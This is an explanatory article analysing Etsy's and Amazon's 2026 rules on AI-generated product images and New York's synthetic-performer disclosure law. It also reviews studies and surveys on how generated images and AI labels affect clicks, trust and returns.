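Read literally, Etsy's 2024 rules required every picture of an ordinary item to be an original photograph, so a jeweller could not add a generated picture of her ring on a model's hand. The new rules allow that picture, but one photograph must meet a much stricter standard than before.

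According to Rijo, Etsy's announcement gave no effective date and did not explain how Etsy would treat existing listings. TechRadar's *Every listing must include at least one photo of the actual item* describes the guidelines as enacted in October. On the day of the announcement, Morton (2026) wrote in *Etsy Bans AI-Generated Patterns, Tightens Listing Photo Rules* that most listings "must now include" the photograph. The rule therefore most likely applied at once, with no published deadline for sellers to fix old listings.

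### Why Etsy changed them

Many active buyers told Etsy they couldn't tell which items involved AI-generated content. Morton reports that Etsy counts this among the top three barriers to shopping there more often. Nicolas (2026) writes in *KI-Versprechen, Amateur-Ergebnisse* that complaints had also grown about goods that had little in common with their pictures.

Etsy had a commercial reason to listen. *Etsy's new CEO cracks down on AI listings* (Wahba, 2026) reports that the company's active buyers fell from about 93 million in 2023 to 86.5 million at the end of 2025. Six days after announcing the rule, Etsy reported its first quarterly rise in active buyers in two years, but the rule can't have caused it because the quarter had already ended.

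Etsy decided not to ban AI tools outright. James Ossman, its vice-president of customer operations, argued that a ban would treat a seller who uses AI for tedious paperwork the same as one who uses it to misrepresent an item. Nearly 90 per cent of Etsy's sellers run their shops alone, so help with paperwork matters to them.

However, the photograph only partly addresses the complaint Etsy cites, that buyers said they couldn't tell which items involved AI. A seller can generate a picture of a fox, print it and take an honest photograph of the print. Etsy relies on disclosure for that problem. Its 2024 Creativity Standards allowed AI-generated art if the seller was open about it, according to Entrepreneur, and sellers must still disclose when they have used AI to create an item. The photograph is better suited to the other complaint, that the goods don't match their pictures.

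### Evidence instead of a statement

Etsy's rule requires a jeweller to show buyers an unedited photograph of a ring. Buyers can then see what the ring looks like, which they could not learn from an "AI-generated" label, and can spot a chipped stone even if the jeweller never noticed the chip.

Buyers can also check the other pictures against the unaltered photograph. If a generated picture of a ring shows six claws around the stone and the photograph shows four, they can see the difference before they pay. Etsy's staff, who will never handle the ring, can make the same comparison.

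The rule creates much less work for honest sellers than for dishonest ones. A jeweller who has the ring can photograph it in a minute, but someone who has only a generated picture must get hold of a ring, copy another shop's photograph or fake one.

Banning every edit is crude, but then nobody has to decide which edits matter, as sellers and regulators must under the EU and Norwegian rules. The real background also helps buyers, since a workbench or a hand gives them some idea of the product's size and the lighting.

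The wording that Rijo quotes doesn't require the photograph to come first in the listing, so a shopper scrolling through search results may see only a generated picture and have to open the listing to find the photograph.

### A ring, a T-shirt and a table

Suppose the jeweller's ring is silver with an oval blue stone. She photographs it on her bench, then uses an image generator to show it on a hand at the beach. The photograph shows the cut of the stone, its approximate colour, the claws and any scratch large enough to show up. If the generator has enlarged the stone, the buyer can tell by comparing the two images. According to Radar Digital, Etsy may hold the jeweller responsible for the refund if the ring that arrives is materially different from the one in the listing.

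The photograph can't show whether the silver is solid or plated, whether the stone is sapphire or glass, or who made the ring. Andrei Hagiu, who studies platforms at Boston University, says in *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy's handmade promise* (Sataua, 2026) that the difference between making an item from scratch and assembling bought parts may be invisible in the finished product. If the jeweller has forty such rings, she will probably photograph the best one.

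The rule gives much less protection to someone buying a printed T-shirt. Suppose a designer draws a fox, and a printing company prints it on a plain cotton shirt each time someone orders one. The designer may show a mockup, which is her drawing laid over a picture of a blank shirt, if she has permission to use that picture. The mockup shows the drawing reliably, because the printer works from the same file. But it would look the same if the ink were dull, the fox came out half the size or the cotton were thin enough to see through.

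Etsy's exception means that a designer with two hundred drawings doesn't have to buy two hundred sample shirts. She could still buy one and photograph it, which would show buyers the cloth and print quality for the whole range. A buyer who orders a shirt with their own name on it gets better evidence than one who orders the fox design, because sellers of customised goods have to show real finished work.

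A joiner who builds oak tables to order can't photograph a table he hasn't built, so he has to show earlier ones. These photographs are good evidence of his joints and finish, but weaker evidence of how the next table will look, since grain and colour vary from board to board. If he adds a generated picture of a walnut version with steel legs, nobody can check its accuracy until he delivers the table. Until then it is a promise, like the pictures of unmade dresses on Alibaba's platforms, though this seller has at least shown that he can build a table.

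A joiner who is just starting out must build a table before he can list one. This is a real expense, but without the requirement, his first customer would pay for a table before the joiner had shown he could build one.

Alibaba's merchants would also have had trouble under Etsy's older rules. In 2024, Etsy required a real photograph of the finished product when a production partner manufactured a seller's own clothing design, so a merchant would have had to make one copy of a dress before listing it.

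### Patterns, seeds and a picnic table

People buy a crochet pattern to make the finished toy, so Etsy requires sellers of patterns, recipes, seeds and similar products to show an unedited photograph of something a person has made or grown with them. It has also banned AI-generated instructions, from knitting patterns to construction plans, because buyers may not find a mistake until they have spent hours and used up materials. In November 2025, sellers had complained to Etsy's chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, about AI-generated crochet patterns that could not produce the toys in their pictures.

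Under this rule, sellers of seeds for plants with bird-shaped leaves would need a photograph of the plant, which nobody can grow. For a crochet pattern, the photograph shows that someone has made the toy at least once, but not that they followed the pattern being sold.

In one case Sataua investigated, a buyer paid $4.38 for picnic-table plans from an Etsy shop called WoodGears. The plans were for a different table from the one pictured, and a cedar industry group offered them free on its website. The photograph belonged to Dan's Outdoor Furniture, which had never given WoodGears permission to use it. WoodGears refunded the money, but the listing was still up about a year and a half after the purchase.

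Nobody has established whether AI played a part in this. A detector for generated images would probably not have flagged the photograph, since it apparently showed a real table. Etsy's rules already required sellers to use their own photographs, so the buyer needed enforcement more than a new rule.

### Cropping and camera software

Sellers may not crop, resize, straighten or adjust the exposure of the required photograph, even when the edit wouldn't materially change how the product looks. Morton notes that this could disrupt the work of sellers who have never used generative AI. Some of these edits would make the picture more accurate. A camera on its automatic setting tends to darken bright scenes, so a white mug on a white cloth can come out grey. Justice Harlan described the same problem with white towels on television.

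Etsy lets the seller put a corrected version beside the unedited photograph. This answers most of the objection, because the extra photograph takes her very little effort, although buyers then have to work out which of the two shows the correct white.

California's rule on edited pictures of property is more lenient. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 723 has required estate agents who advertise a home with a digitally altered picture to disclose the alteration and give buyers access to the original, for example through a link. The law covers changes such as added furniture or new paint, but not cropping, straightening or ordinary exposure corrections that leave the property looking the same. Buyers can compare the two versions and see what the agent changed. Etsy's rule doesn't guarantee this, because the real photograph and the generated picture may show different sides of a ring. Unlike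 Etsy buyers, home buyers can also usually visit the house before paying for it.

Phone cameras also complicate Etsy's ban on editing, because they commonly merge several exposures, sharpen edges and adjust colours before the seller sees the picture. According to Morton, Etsy has not explained how it will tell this automatic processing from deliberate edits. It could limit the ban to changes sellers make after taking the photograph, but it would then need a separate rule for filters, which can alter a picture while someone is taking it, as the British tanning cases showed.

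### Fake photographs and nearly six million sellers

A seller can also generate the required photograph. An image generator can show an invented ring on a scratched workbench, and Etsy receives only the image file, not the ring. If the fake is good and the hidden marks identifying it as generated are gone, the listing appears to comply. It may mislead buyers more than it would have without the rule, because they have been told to expect a real photograph.

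The rule still makes a faker easier to deal with once Etsy finds one. Etsy would have to know what the goods look like to enforce a rule about accuracy, but a listing whose only "photograph" came from a generator breaks the new rule whatever the ring looks like. Etsy could also ask a suspected seller for another photograph, with the ring next to a handwritten code. Etsy's *Our House Rules* already provides for requests for more photographs of vintage items. An honest jeweller could respond within minutes, while a faker would have to generate a second picture that matched the first in every detail.

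The number of sellers makes this hard to do routinely. *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Etsy had 5.8 million active sellers in the third quarter of 2026. If each had ten listings and staff spent ten seconds on each required photograph, about 80 people could look at all 58 million in a year. A company of Etsy's size could afford that, but ten seconds is rarely enough to establish whether a ring exists. Hagiu calls such determinations costly and expects enforcement to be imperfect. He has proposed separating permission to sell on Etsy from certification, so that Etsy could let people sell without first verifying everything.

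Etsy has promised to remove more listings as its detection tools improve and to make misleading AI pictures easier to report. At first, though, Etsy will use reports of suspected AI misuse to improve its systems, and they won't automatically lead to penalties, according to Radar Digital. A listing may therefore stay up after a buyer reports it. Etsy says in its seller policy that it assumes no responsibility for the accuracy of listings.

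Faster automatic removal also risks taking down listings that follow the rule. A jeweller could lose hers just before Christmas if a detector mistakes her phone photograph for a generated one. Sellers were already complaining about automated enforcement during Goyal's question session in 2025, according to Value Added Resource's *Incoming Etsy CEO Says AI Will Help Sellers*.

On 26 October, days after the announcement, Etsy published terms of use that allowed it and its partners to train AI on members' content. Some sellers closed their shops in protest, including the greeting card artist Aaron Millard, who had made 11,200 sales in eight years. Goyal revised the terms on 23 November to rule out training AI to replicate sellers' products. The revised terms take effect on 16 December and still allow other AI training on sellers' content, which presumably includes the unedited photographs they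 now have to upload.

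## Amazon's generated pictures in search and listings

Etsy's rule applies to pictures that sellers upload, but Amazon now also generates its own. On 3 June 2026 it launched a search feature that creates images of products that don't exist as a shopper types. When the shopper chooses an image, the feature looks for real goods that resemble it. Customers in the United States can use it in Amazon's Shopping app on iPhone and Android. It covers clothing and home goods, and Amazon plans to add more categories.

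### From a few words to a rug

Suppose a shopper types "round rug" into the app. Generated pictures of round rugs appear among the suggestions below the search bar. When she adds "blue and cream", the pictures change to match, and they keep changing as she adds more words. She taps the one closest to what she has in mind, and Amazon searches for real products that look similar.

Amazon says the feature helps people find things they can't name. A shopper may want a shirt with a draped collar without knowing the term "cowl neck", or a couch with woven side panels without knowing the word "rattan". Her keyword search can miss these products because sellers use terms she doesn't know, but she can recognise what she wants in a picture.

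Amazon's press team told the technology site Android Central on 5 June that the images are "visual representations of the keywords customers are typing". According to Android Central's *Amazon clears the air about its AI-generated images*, the words "AI image" appear beneath the search bar, and the app invites shoppers to "Find products that look like these AI images". A day before Amazon's statement, PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, wrote that a casual user in the middle of a search could still miss that the pictures were synthetic. Neither Amazon nor PPC Land gave evidence of how many shoppers notice the label.

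The rug in the picture isn't for sale, so the picture can't misrepresent any particular rug. By Abell's test, the shopper can't learn about one from it either, because the picture depends on the words she typed and would look the same if Amazon had no round rugs.

In the same announcement, Amazon introduced generated collages for searches such as "women's silk shirt". The collages have titles like "Urban luxe" and "Soft elegance", and tapping one opens a page of real items. It is unclear from the announcement whether the generator redraws the clothes or only arranges existing pictures of them. If it redraws them, the collages could show real products with the wrong details.

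### A sofa that nobody sells

In 9to5Google's *Amazon now generates images of fake products*, the editor Ben Schoon predicted that shoppers would be confused when they couldn't find the product Amazon had just shown them. Weisberger (2026), in *Amazon uses AI to invent products you can’t buy*, complained of "a perfect-looking product that nobody sells". PPC Land gave the example of a terracotta linen sofa with clean, angular legs. A shopper who taps the picture may get a page of sofas that match it only loosely, and those sofas will look worse than if the shopper had never seen the picture.

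This disappointment usually comes before the shopper has paid, so it harms her much less than receiving a resin mug harms someone who ordered crystal. She can still look at each real listing and decide against it. But she may also assume that a real product shares details with the generated picture. If she asked for linen and saw linen, she may think the similar sofa she opens next is linen too.

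Schoon thought Amazon's aim was good but would have preferred real catalogue photographs in the suggestions. If Amazon stocks a round blue and cream rug, a photograph of it would show the shopper the same features, and she could buy it. If Amazon doesn't stock one, the generated picture raises her hopes for a rug she can't buy there. Amazon could answer that using an invented rug avoids favouring one seller over the others. It could also argue that a generated picture can isolate the feature she is trying to describe, such as the draped collar, while a photograph comes with a particular brand, price and colour.

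Matching by appearance is also better at finding a shape or pattern than a material. A shopper who learns the word "rattan" can search for it, and a seller who uses the word is making a claim about the material. If she instead taps a picture of a rattan couch, Amazon looks for furniture that resembles it, and woven plastic can look very much like rattan. She still has to read the listing to find out what the couch is made of.

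Amazon's generated images might also affect how sellers make their pictures. If Amazon's search favours listings that look like these images, sellers who generate pictures in the same style could gain an advantage over those who use accurate but dull photographs. Amazon hasn't published how it ranks matching listings, so this is only a possibility.

Amazon has released no data on whether the feature helps people find what they want, buy more or return less. PPC Land noted at the launch that conversion figures were not yet available, and none seem to have appeared since. The figures that do exist concern Amazon's other tools:

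- Visual searches worldwide rose 70 per cent in the year to October 2024.
- The launch of Lens Live, which identifies products through a phone's camera, increased use of Amazon's camera search by 13 per cent.
- Shoppers who used its AI assistant, Rufus, bought at rates more than 60 per cent higher than those who didn't.

The first two figures measure use, which could rise simply because poor results make shoppers search again. The third compares shoppers who ask an assistant about a product with those who don't, and the first group may already be closer to buying. None of the three measures whether a generated picture of a rug helps shoppers find a rug they are happy with.

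### Host, toolmaker and author

Amazon's software generates images for search with no seller involved. In most listings, sellers supply the pictures and Amazon displays them, as it did with the "crystal" mugs that Bellingcat investigated. Sellers can also use Amazon's software to produce a picture and then decide whether to publish it.

Amazon requires the main image of a seller's listing to show "the actual product being sold (no illustrations)", according to *Product Image Requirements and Best Practices*, a post by Amazon staff member TaylorR_Amazon. The background must be pure white, the product should fill at least 85 per cent of the frame, and the picture must not include props that don't come with the purchase. Additional images can show the product in use. The post doesn't mention image generators. A photorealistic picture generated from text may not count as an illustration, but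 it seems to break the rule because it doesn't show the actual product.

The white background in Amazon's main images keeps out generated kitchens and armchairs, but it also removes anything a buyer could use to judge size. Etsy, by contrast, requires a real background in at least one photograph.

Several sellers often share one Amazon listing for the same product. Jameson_Amazon, another staff member, explained in a January 2025 forum thread that Amazon then selects the pictures that best meet its requirements. It may also reject, remove or alter pictures that don't comply. A shop can therefore end up selling a coat under a picture it neither took nor chose. One seller replied to TaylorR_Amazon that his company had uploaded compliant photographs to listings created by others, but that Amazon would not use them.

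Sellers also complain that Amazon enforces the rules unevenly. A binocular seller looked at the top 20 products in the category and found that all but a few had main images that broke the rules, with hands, several views or added birds. Seller_FkcLUqQgvJqO4, in *Main Image Policy Violations Increasing*, objected to main images that looked like advertising banners and complained that Amazon's reporting tool rejected reports automatically. These sellers have an interest in getting competitors' listings removed. Still, anyone can see a hand or a banner in a picture, and if Amazon misses those, it will have much more trouble spotting polyester that a generator has made look like wool. But Amazon keeps many sellers' goods in its own warehouses, so unlike Etsy, it could sometimes compare a picture with the product.

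Amazon lets sellers enter the address of a product page on their own website. Its software drafts a new listing from the details there, and the seller edits the draft before submitting it, according to Amazon's guide for sellers. Since 2023, Amazon's advertising business has also offered an image generator that puts an advertiser's product into a generated scene. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Amazon is requiring sellers to label AI-generated people in product images* that a growing number of sellers use AI, including Amazon's tools, for text, pictures and other promotional material. The software works from a web page or a photograph rather than the physical product, so the seller has to check that the result matches the product.

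That check disappears when Amazon adds a picture the seller didn't request. In *AI review aggregation now appearing on images?*, Seller_if7VWRwO4viex described a new picture that Amazon had generated and placed second in a listing, overlaid with "key features based on reviews" that its AI had compiled. The seller thought the summary was useless and suspected that it was driving shoppers away. One seller's falling sales can't establish that, since prices, competitors and the season also change. But the complaint shows how responsibility can become divided, because Amazon chose the picture even though it knew the product mainly from other people's reviews and the seller knew it directly.

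Foley (2026), in *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon*, reported in August that users of several platforms, not only shopping sites, were objecting to photographs that the companies had generated or edited without their consent. Amazon had similarly published whole listings for the stationer Sarah Burzio's products without asking her.

### New York's law on synthetic performers

On 22 July 2026 Amazon told sellers they must tag pictures and videos containing photorealistic AI-generated people. The notice came six weeks after a New York law on such people in advertising took effect. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) records that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 11 December 2025 and that it applied from 9 June 2026.

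The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset created, reproduced or modified with generative AI or a software algorithm. The asset must be intended to create the impression of a human performer giving a visual or audiovisual performance, and viewers must not be able to recognise it as any identifiable real performer. The definition therefore excludes a generated copy of a famous actor, though other laws protect the actor's likeness.

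A business that produces or creates an advertisement for goods or services must "conspicuously disclose" any synthetic performer that it actually knows is in the advertisement. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law doesn't specify whether each listing counts as a separate violation. If each one does, a shop with 200 unlabelled listings could owe $996,000.

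The law exempts audio advertisements and the use of AI only to translate a human performer's words. It also exempts advertisements for films, video games and similar works if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself. Newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and other advertising media aren't liable for publishing an unlabelled advertisement. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law gives private individuals no express right to sue, so the state's attorney general would probably enforce it.

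SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, was the law's biggest supporter, according to Huamani's *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). Hochul presented the law as protection for consumers and creative workers. The American Association of Advertising Agencies objected that it would burden brands and create uncertainty about compliance, and New York's broadcasters thought its definition was too broad. The definition may well cover more than actors. Practical Ecommerce suggests that it could include a generated picture of two feet in sandals.

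The law firm Crowell & Moring explains that traditional disclosure rules depend on whether an advertisement misleads consumers, while this one depends on whether they could mistake an artificial person for a real one. Norway's retouching mark has almost the opposite scope, since it covers real people but not generated ones.

### How Amazon's tag works

To comply with Amazon's rule on AI-generated people, a seller must use a metadata editor to add the keyword "contains-synthetic-performer" to the picture's dc:subject field before uploading it. ChannelX's *Amazon AI Generated People image and video rules* (2026) explains that the rule applies in all of Amazon's stores worldwide, so a British seller has to follow it even if she never sells to anyone in New York. The rule covers product pictures, lifestyle pictures, videos and enhanced descriptions, which Amazon calls A+ content.

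She doesn't need the tag if the picture shows no people, if the people in it aren't photorealistic, or if they are characters from a film, game or similar work. Pictures that show only real people are also exempt, even if she has altered those people with AI.

Sellers type the keyword themselves, and no cryptographic signature ties it to the picture, so it is much easier to add or leave out than the signed metadata that EU providers use. Amazon's rule therefore depends on sellers being honest, unless Amazon also checks for generated people in other ways.

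Shoppers can't see the keyword. Amazon promises to add a visible indicator "where applicable" but has not explained when it will appear or how prominent it will be. New York's law requires a conspicuous disclosure in the advertisement itself, so if the seller tags the file and no indicator appears, she may have met Amazon's requirement and still be breaking the law.

The exemption for altered people could cause a similar problem. Suppose she photographs a friend in a coat and uses an image generator to replace the friend's face with an invented one. Under Amazon's rule, she could argue that the picture shows a real person altered with AI. New York's definition includes "modified" assets, so she might still have to disclose the invented woman.

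### The wrong coat on a labelled model

Suppose the seller's coat is thin polyester with plastic buttons. She has an image generator draw a woman wearing it on a city street, and the picture shows thick wool and horn buttons. She adds the keyword, and Amazon displays a clear notice that the image includes AI-generated people. She has followed Amazon's tagging rule and New York's law, but the notice doesn't cover the coat, and a shopper who orders the wool coat in the picture will receive a polyester one.

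The notice warns the shopper that nobody tried the coat on for the picture. But she might conclude that only the woman is artificial, and that the seller photographed the coat and added a model afterwards. She would then trust the picture of the wool and buttons more than she should.

The seller could avoid the notice by generating the same woollen coat on a hanger, because Amazon's tag and New York's law apply only to pictures with artificial people. She could also avoid it by photographing a real woman in the polyester coat and having the generator change only the fabric. Both pictures would still break Amazon's image rules and general consumer law by misrepresenting the coat.

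A competitor who shows her own coat accurately on a generated model has to disclose the model. Practical Ecommerce objects that the notice is in effect a warning that leads shoppers to distrust a lawful picture. In this example, shoppers would have more reason to distrust the picture of the coat on the hanger, which carries no notice.

Google's *AI-generated content* requires every AI-generated image in a shopping listing to carry metadata identifying it as such, whether or not it shows a person. This rule would cover the hanger picture. A seller who submitted that picture of the woollen coat to both companies would have to tag it for Google but not for Amazon, and she could meet both requirements without correcting the fabric in it.

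## What has been measured: sales, trust and returns

A seller who advertises polyester coats with a generated picture of a woollen one may get more orders, more returns, or both. A shop could test this by showing that picture to a random half of its visitors and a photograph of the real coat to the other half, then comparing orders and returns. No published study appears to have done this for generated product images. Researchers have measured clicks and orders, and pollsters have asked shoppers for their opinions, but there is very little evidence about what happens after delivery.

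### Clicks and orders

Vipshop, a Chinese online retailer, tested six uses of generated content with A/B tests, in which software splits visitors between two versions of a page. Generated pictures of models had the largest effect. They raised the click-through rate by 2.74 per cent and the conversion rate by 4.73 per cent, enough to add an estimated 0.63 per cent to the value of sales across the app. The gain may be explained by how little Vipshop's merchants spend on product pictures, and replacing poor photographs with good ones might have worked just as well.

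The 17.27 per cent rise in conversion at Alibaba is much larger, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of pictures because Lin and colleagues compared different garments from the same store.

Attractive pictures were linked to higher sales before image generators were widely used. For *Understanding Image Quality and Trust in Peer-to-Peer Marketplaces*, Ma, Mezghani and colleagues (2018) paid people to rate the appeal of about 25,000 pictures of second-hand shoes and handbags from 1 to 5. They trained a model on the ratings and applied it to 164,000 eBay listings, half of which had led to a sale. Listings whose pictures scored higher were more likely to sell, although the number of views predicted sales better. In a separate test, good photographs by ordinary sellers earned more trust than stock images.

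The raters judged only how appealing each picture was and never saw the shoes, so a picture could score 5 even if it didn't show a hole in the sole.

In *AI in disguise*, researchers working with a display-advertising platform analysed more than 16 billion ad views and 116 million clicks. The ads came from over 7,000 advertisers in nearly 50 product categories. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that the researchers used a situation close to random assignment but didn't assign images at random themselves. Ads with generated images got more clicks than those with human-made ones, but only if the images didn't look like AI. Advertisers therefore have a reason to make generated images that pass for photographs.

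Not every study has found the same result. *Research*, Peruta's 2026 article for Harvard Business Review, describes a study of 3,000 American consumers in which AI-generated advertisements did worse than human-made ones even when people couldn't tell them apart. Picture quality could explain the difference, since the results of a study of a few advertisements depend heavily on which ones the researcher picks. The click data are larger in scale, but they record clicks on banners rather than purchases.

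A marketplace may also gain from having fewer generated pictures. In 2024 the Indian food-delivery company Zomato banned AI-generated pictures of dishes, and its rival Swiggy served as a comparison. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at Swiggy from the change at Zomato, which removes anything that affected both companies equally, such as a public holiday. If orders had grown by 12 per cent at Zomato and 7 per cent at Swiggy, for example, the estimated effect of the ban would be 5 percentage points.

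Zomato's restaurants gained orders and revenue relative to Swiggy's, and customers became more willing to try restaurants they had never ordered from. The gap was widest against Swiggy restaurants whose pictures looked most AI-generated. But the comparison can't separate the ban's effect from that of anything else that happened only at Zomato, including publicity about the ban, and two companies are a small sample.

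The Zomato and Vipshop results can both be right. A single restaurant may win orders from its neighbours by using a glossier, generated image of its curry. If every restaurant does this, diners have less reason to believe any of the pictures, and some may order elsewhere. The platform would then gain more from a ban than any one restaurant would gain from complying with it.

### Returns

No study appears to have reported return rates for the same goods shown in a generated image and in a photograph. The closest evidence is Alibaba's 7.9 per cent fall in returns, but that comparison was again between different garments.

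The best randomised evidence on generative AI and returns comes from tests of text rather than product images. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* covers seven field experiments that a large cross-border shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024, with samples ranging from tens of thousands to tens of millions of users or products. The platform tested generative AI in a chatbot for shoppers, search queries, product descriptions, marketing messages, advertisement titles, responses to payment disputes and live chat translation.

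The chatbot raised sales by up to 16.3 per cent, and changes to product descriptions and search queries raised them by about 2 to 3 per cent. Most of the gain came from more people buying, and order sizes hardly changed. Return rates didn't rise, and in some cases they fell.

Assuming the same for pictures would be risky. A generated description can misstate the fabric of a dress, but the shopper can usually look at a picture of it. If the picture is also generated, she has nothing left to check the description against. One of the researchers was also an employee of the platform during the project, and two were consultants to it.

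There is better evidence that informative photographs go with fewer returns. Gies College of Business (2026) describes research that combined product reviews with sales and return data. Customers were less likely to return an item if its reviews included photographs of it in use, such as a parka in the snow or a rope on a rock climb, than if they had only text or a picture of the item fresh out of the box. Text about fit was an exception, which suggests that shoppers don't need a picture to learn that a jacket runs small.

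Sales records alone can't show that the photographs caused the difference, because people may be keener to photograph a good parka than a bad one. To learn what customers were thinking, the researchers also ran an experiment in which people read a review of a hiking jacket and answered questions, including how warm they thought the jacket was.

A seller can easily generate a picture of a parka in the snow that may look just like a customer's photograph. But the customer had worn the parka and could report whether it kept her warm. The generated picture would look the same if the parka had no lining, so there is no reason to expect it to reduce returns in the same way.

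Virtual try-on could raise or lower returns. A shopper who sees that a cut doesn't suit her may not order the dress, avoiding a return. Another may order a medium because the software showed it fitting her perfectly, then send it back when it doesn't fit. A useful trial would count returns for poor fit separately from those for the wrong colour or cloth. It would also have to count the orders that shoppers decided not to place, because a tool that discouraged all but the surest buyers would lower both the return rate and the seller's income.

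### What an AI label changes

According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, researchers at New York University and Emory University, including Anindya Ghose and Hyesoo Lee, compared advertisements made by human experts, experts' advertisements modified by AI, and advertisements made entirely by AI. They also tested labels on the generated advertisements.

Clicks and intention to buy were highest when AI had created both the advertisement and the product's packaging, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. Unless the manufacturer adopts the new packaging, these most effective advertisements show a box or bottle that no buyer will receive.

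Labelling had the opposite effect. In the field test, disclosing the use of AI cut the click-through rate by about 31.5 per cent. That loss gives sellers a strong reason to leave labels off, and it is larger than some of the fines they risk by doing so.

The drop doesn't mean that the label helped people avoid bad products. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on beauty and meaning when researchers presented them as AI-generated. In a shop, a label could likewise put people off an accurate picture of a good lamp.

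To find out whether labels help buyers, researchers would need to test how well people can predict what a product is like from its picture, with and without a label. They could show shoppers generated pictures of coats, some accurate and some not, ask them to estimate the fabric, colour and thickness, and then have them handle the coats. No experiment on product labels appears to have done this. The trials of labels on retouched bodies measured how viewers felt about their own bodies, so they don't answer the question.

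A hypothetical example illustrates what such an experiment might find. Suppose half the listings on a marketplace use generated pictures and half use photographs, and the goods fail to match the picture in 20 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. Without labels, a shopper who picks a listing at random has a 12.5 per cent chance of a mismatch. If every generated picture is labelled, she knows that her risk is 20 per cent for a labelled listing and 5 per cent for an unlabelled one.

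That is useful to her, but she still can't tell which of the labelled listings to avoid, and four out of five of them are accurate. These percentages are invented because nobody has published the real ones. If honest sellers label their pictures and dishonest ones don't, the labelled listings may be safer, and a shopper who avoids them will do worse than one who ignores the labels.

### What shoppers report

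For a survey published in November 2026, Baymard asked 2,273 American online shoppers how knowing that a product image was AI-generated would affect their confidence in buying. Toneguzzi (2026), in *Shoppers Want AI to Help Them Shop, Not to Fix Their Problems*, gives the answers:

- 25 per cent would be slightly less confident.
- 18 per cent would be much less confident.
- 17 per cent wouldn't feel confident enough to buy.
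- 18 per cent thought it would make no difference.

The first three groups make up the 60 per cent in Baymard's headline finding, but many of those people might still buy. The question also covered any AI-generated product image, so one shopper may have been judging an invented coat and another a real coat in front of an invented wall. Baymard's co-founder Christian Holst distinguishes between the two. He thinks AI can help with lifestyle backgrounds, but that the core product photographs need to be real.

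These answers conflict with the click data less than they seem to, because Baymard asked about images that shoppers know to be generated, while the successful advertisements in *AI in disguise* had images that didn't look generated. People can dislike generated images on principle and still click on ones they don't recognise as generated.

People also often misjudge real products. Dynamic Business' *Why that 'perfect' product photo might be costing shoppers trust* reports on an October 2026 Auros.ai survey of 4,000 adults, giving figures for the 1,000 Australians in the sample. Respondents saw six images and judged whether each product was real, AI-enhanced or entirely AI-generated. The table shows the results for three real products.

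| Real product | Correctly identified it | Thought it was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug shaped like a car engine (AI-enhanced picture) | 20% | 62% |
| Rug with a 3D waterfall design (AI-enhanced picture) | 8% | 74% |
| Bedsheet | 37% | 40% |

Auros chose the products, and a waterfall rug is odd enough that people could reasonably doubt it was real. The bedsheet result is more worrying for honest sellers, because a bedsheet is an ordinary product and more people still thought it was fake than recognised it as real.

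Of the Australians, 59 per cent didn't trust products advertised with AI to match their description, and 42 per cent had felt duped by such advertising. Among those who had bought something advertised with AI, 25 per cent said the advertising was accurate and 13 per cent said the product didn't match it, with the rest unaccounted for. Only 34 per cent of respondents felt confident that they could tell a real product from a generated one in a picture, so many must have been guessing whether AI was used in the advertisement for something they bought.

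Auros also has an interest in the results. It calls itself "the human network behind AI", and its regional manager cited the findings when advising brands to test their AI with real consumers. Like the Singles' Day poll in China, the survey is better evidence of shoppers' suspicion than of how often pictures mislead them.

Answers also depend heavily on the wording. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) found that 49 per cent of Americans viewed businesses' use of AI to create advertisements negatively and 19 per cent positively, but 53 per cent found it acceptable for businesses to use AI for the final text, images or video. AI-generated people and voices were unacceptable to 62 per cent, even with a clear disclosure. Gallup asked about advertising in general, and people who object to AI-generated actors may not mind a photo of a real frying pan in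 an AI-generated kitchen.

### Why returns are a poor measure of deception

Shoppers in the United States report making fewer returns as image generators have spread, though one might expect returns to rise if false pictures were common. Feibel Meerwald (2026), in *Ecommerce Quantitative UX*, describes another Baymard survey, of 1,083 online shoppers. The share who had returned nothing in the past year rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 44 per cent in 2026, while the share who had made more than one return fell from 44 to 28 per cent.

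Shops may have become better at helping people choose. But Feibel Meerwald also suggests that people may be keeping the wrong items because they are tired of return fees and short deadlines. Either explanation would account for a lower return rate, but buyers would be better off only if shops were helping them choose better.

American online shops had a return rate of 19.3 per cent in 2025, according to figures from the National Retail Federation and the returns company Happy Returns in Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake*. Many returns have nothing to do with the picture. A buyer may send back an accurately photographed dress because it is tight at the shoulders or because she has found a nicer one. About 9 per cent of all American retail returns, including those to physical shops, were fraudulent.

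Deceived buyers often don't return anything. Someone who pays six dollars for a flat acrylic ornament is unlikely to spend four dollars and half an hour posting it back. In the Auros survey, only 36 per cent of Australians who had bought a falsely advertised product asked for a refund, so counting only refund requests would miss nearly two thirds of these buyers. Another 27 per cent gave the product away, 19 per cent threw it away and 10 per cent resold it.

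The reasons buyers give for returns are too coarse to separate these cases. Suppose a return form offers "too small", "changed my mind" and "not as described". A woman orders a dress that hangs loosely in a generated picture, finds it is cut narrow, and ticks "too small", so the shop records a sizing problem. Another buyer ticks "not as described" because the belt is missing from the parcel, and the shop records what looks like a complaint about the listing.

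In informal markets, there may be no returns to measure. Rahman and Sultana (2026), in *Bonik Somiti*, studied buying and selling through social media in Bangladesh, where people respond to fraud by posting screenshots and warnings in Facebook groups. They surveyed 124 people and interviewed 36, including buyers, sellers, police officers, bank staff and people who run fraud-alert groups. Participants described manipulated reputations, trouble telling whether products were genuine, and sellers who changed identity after cheating someone. The warnings posted in these groups were scattered and hard to verify, and seldom led to a resolution.

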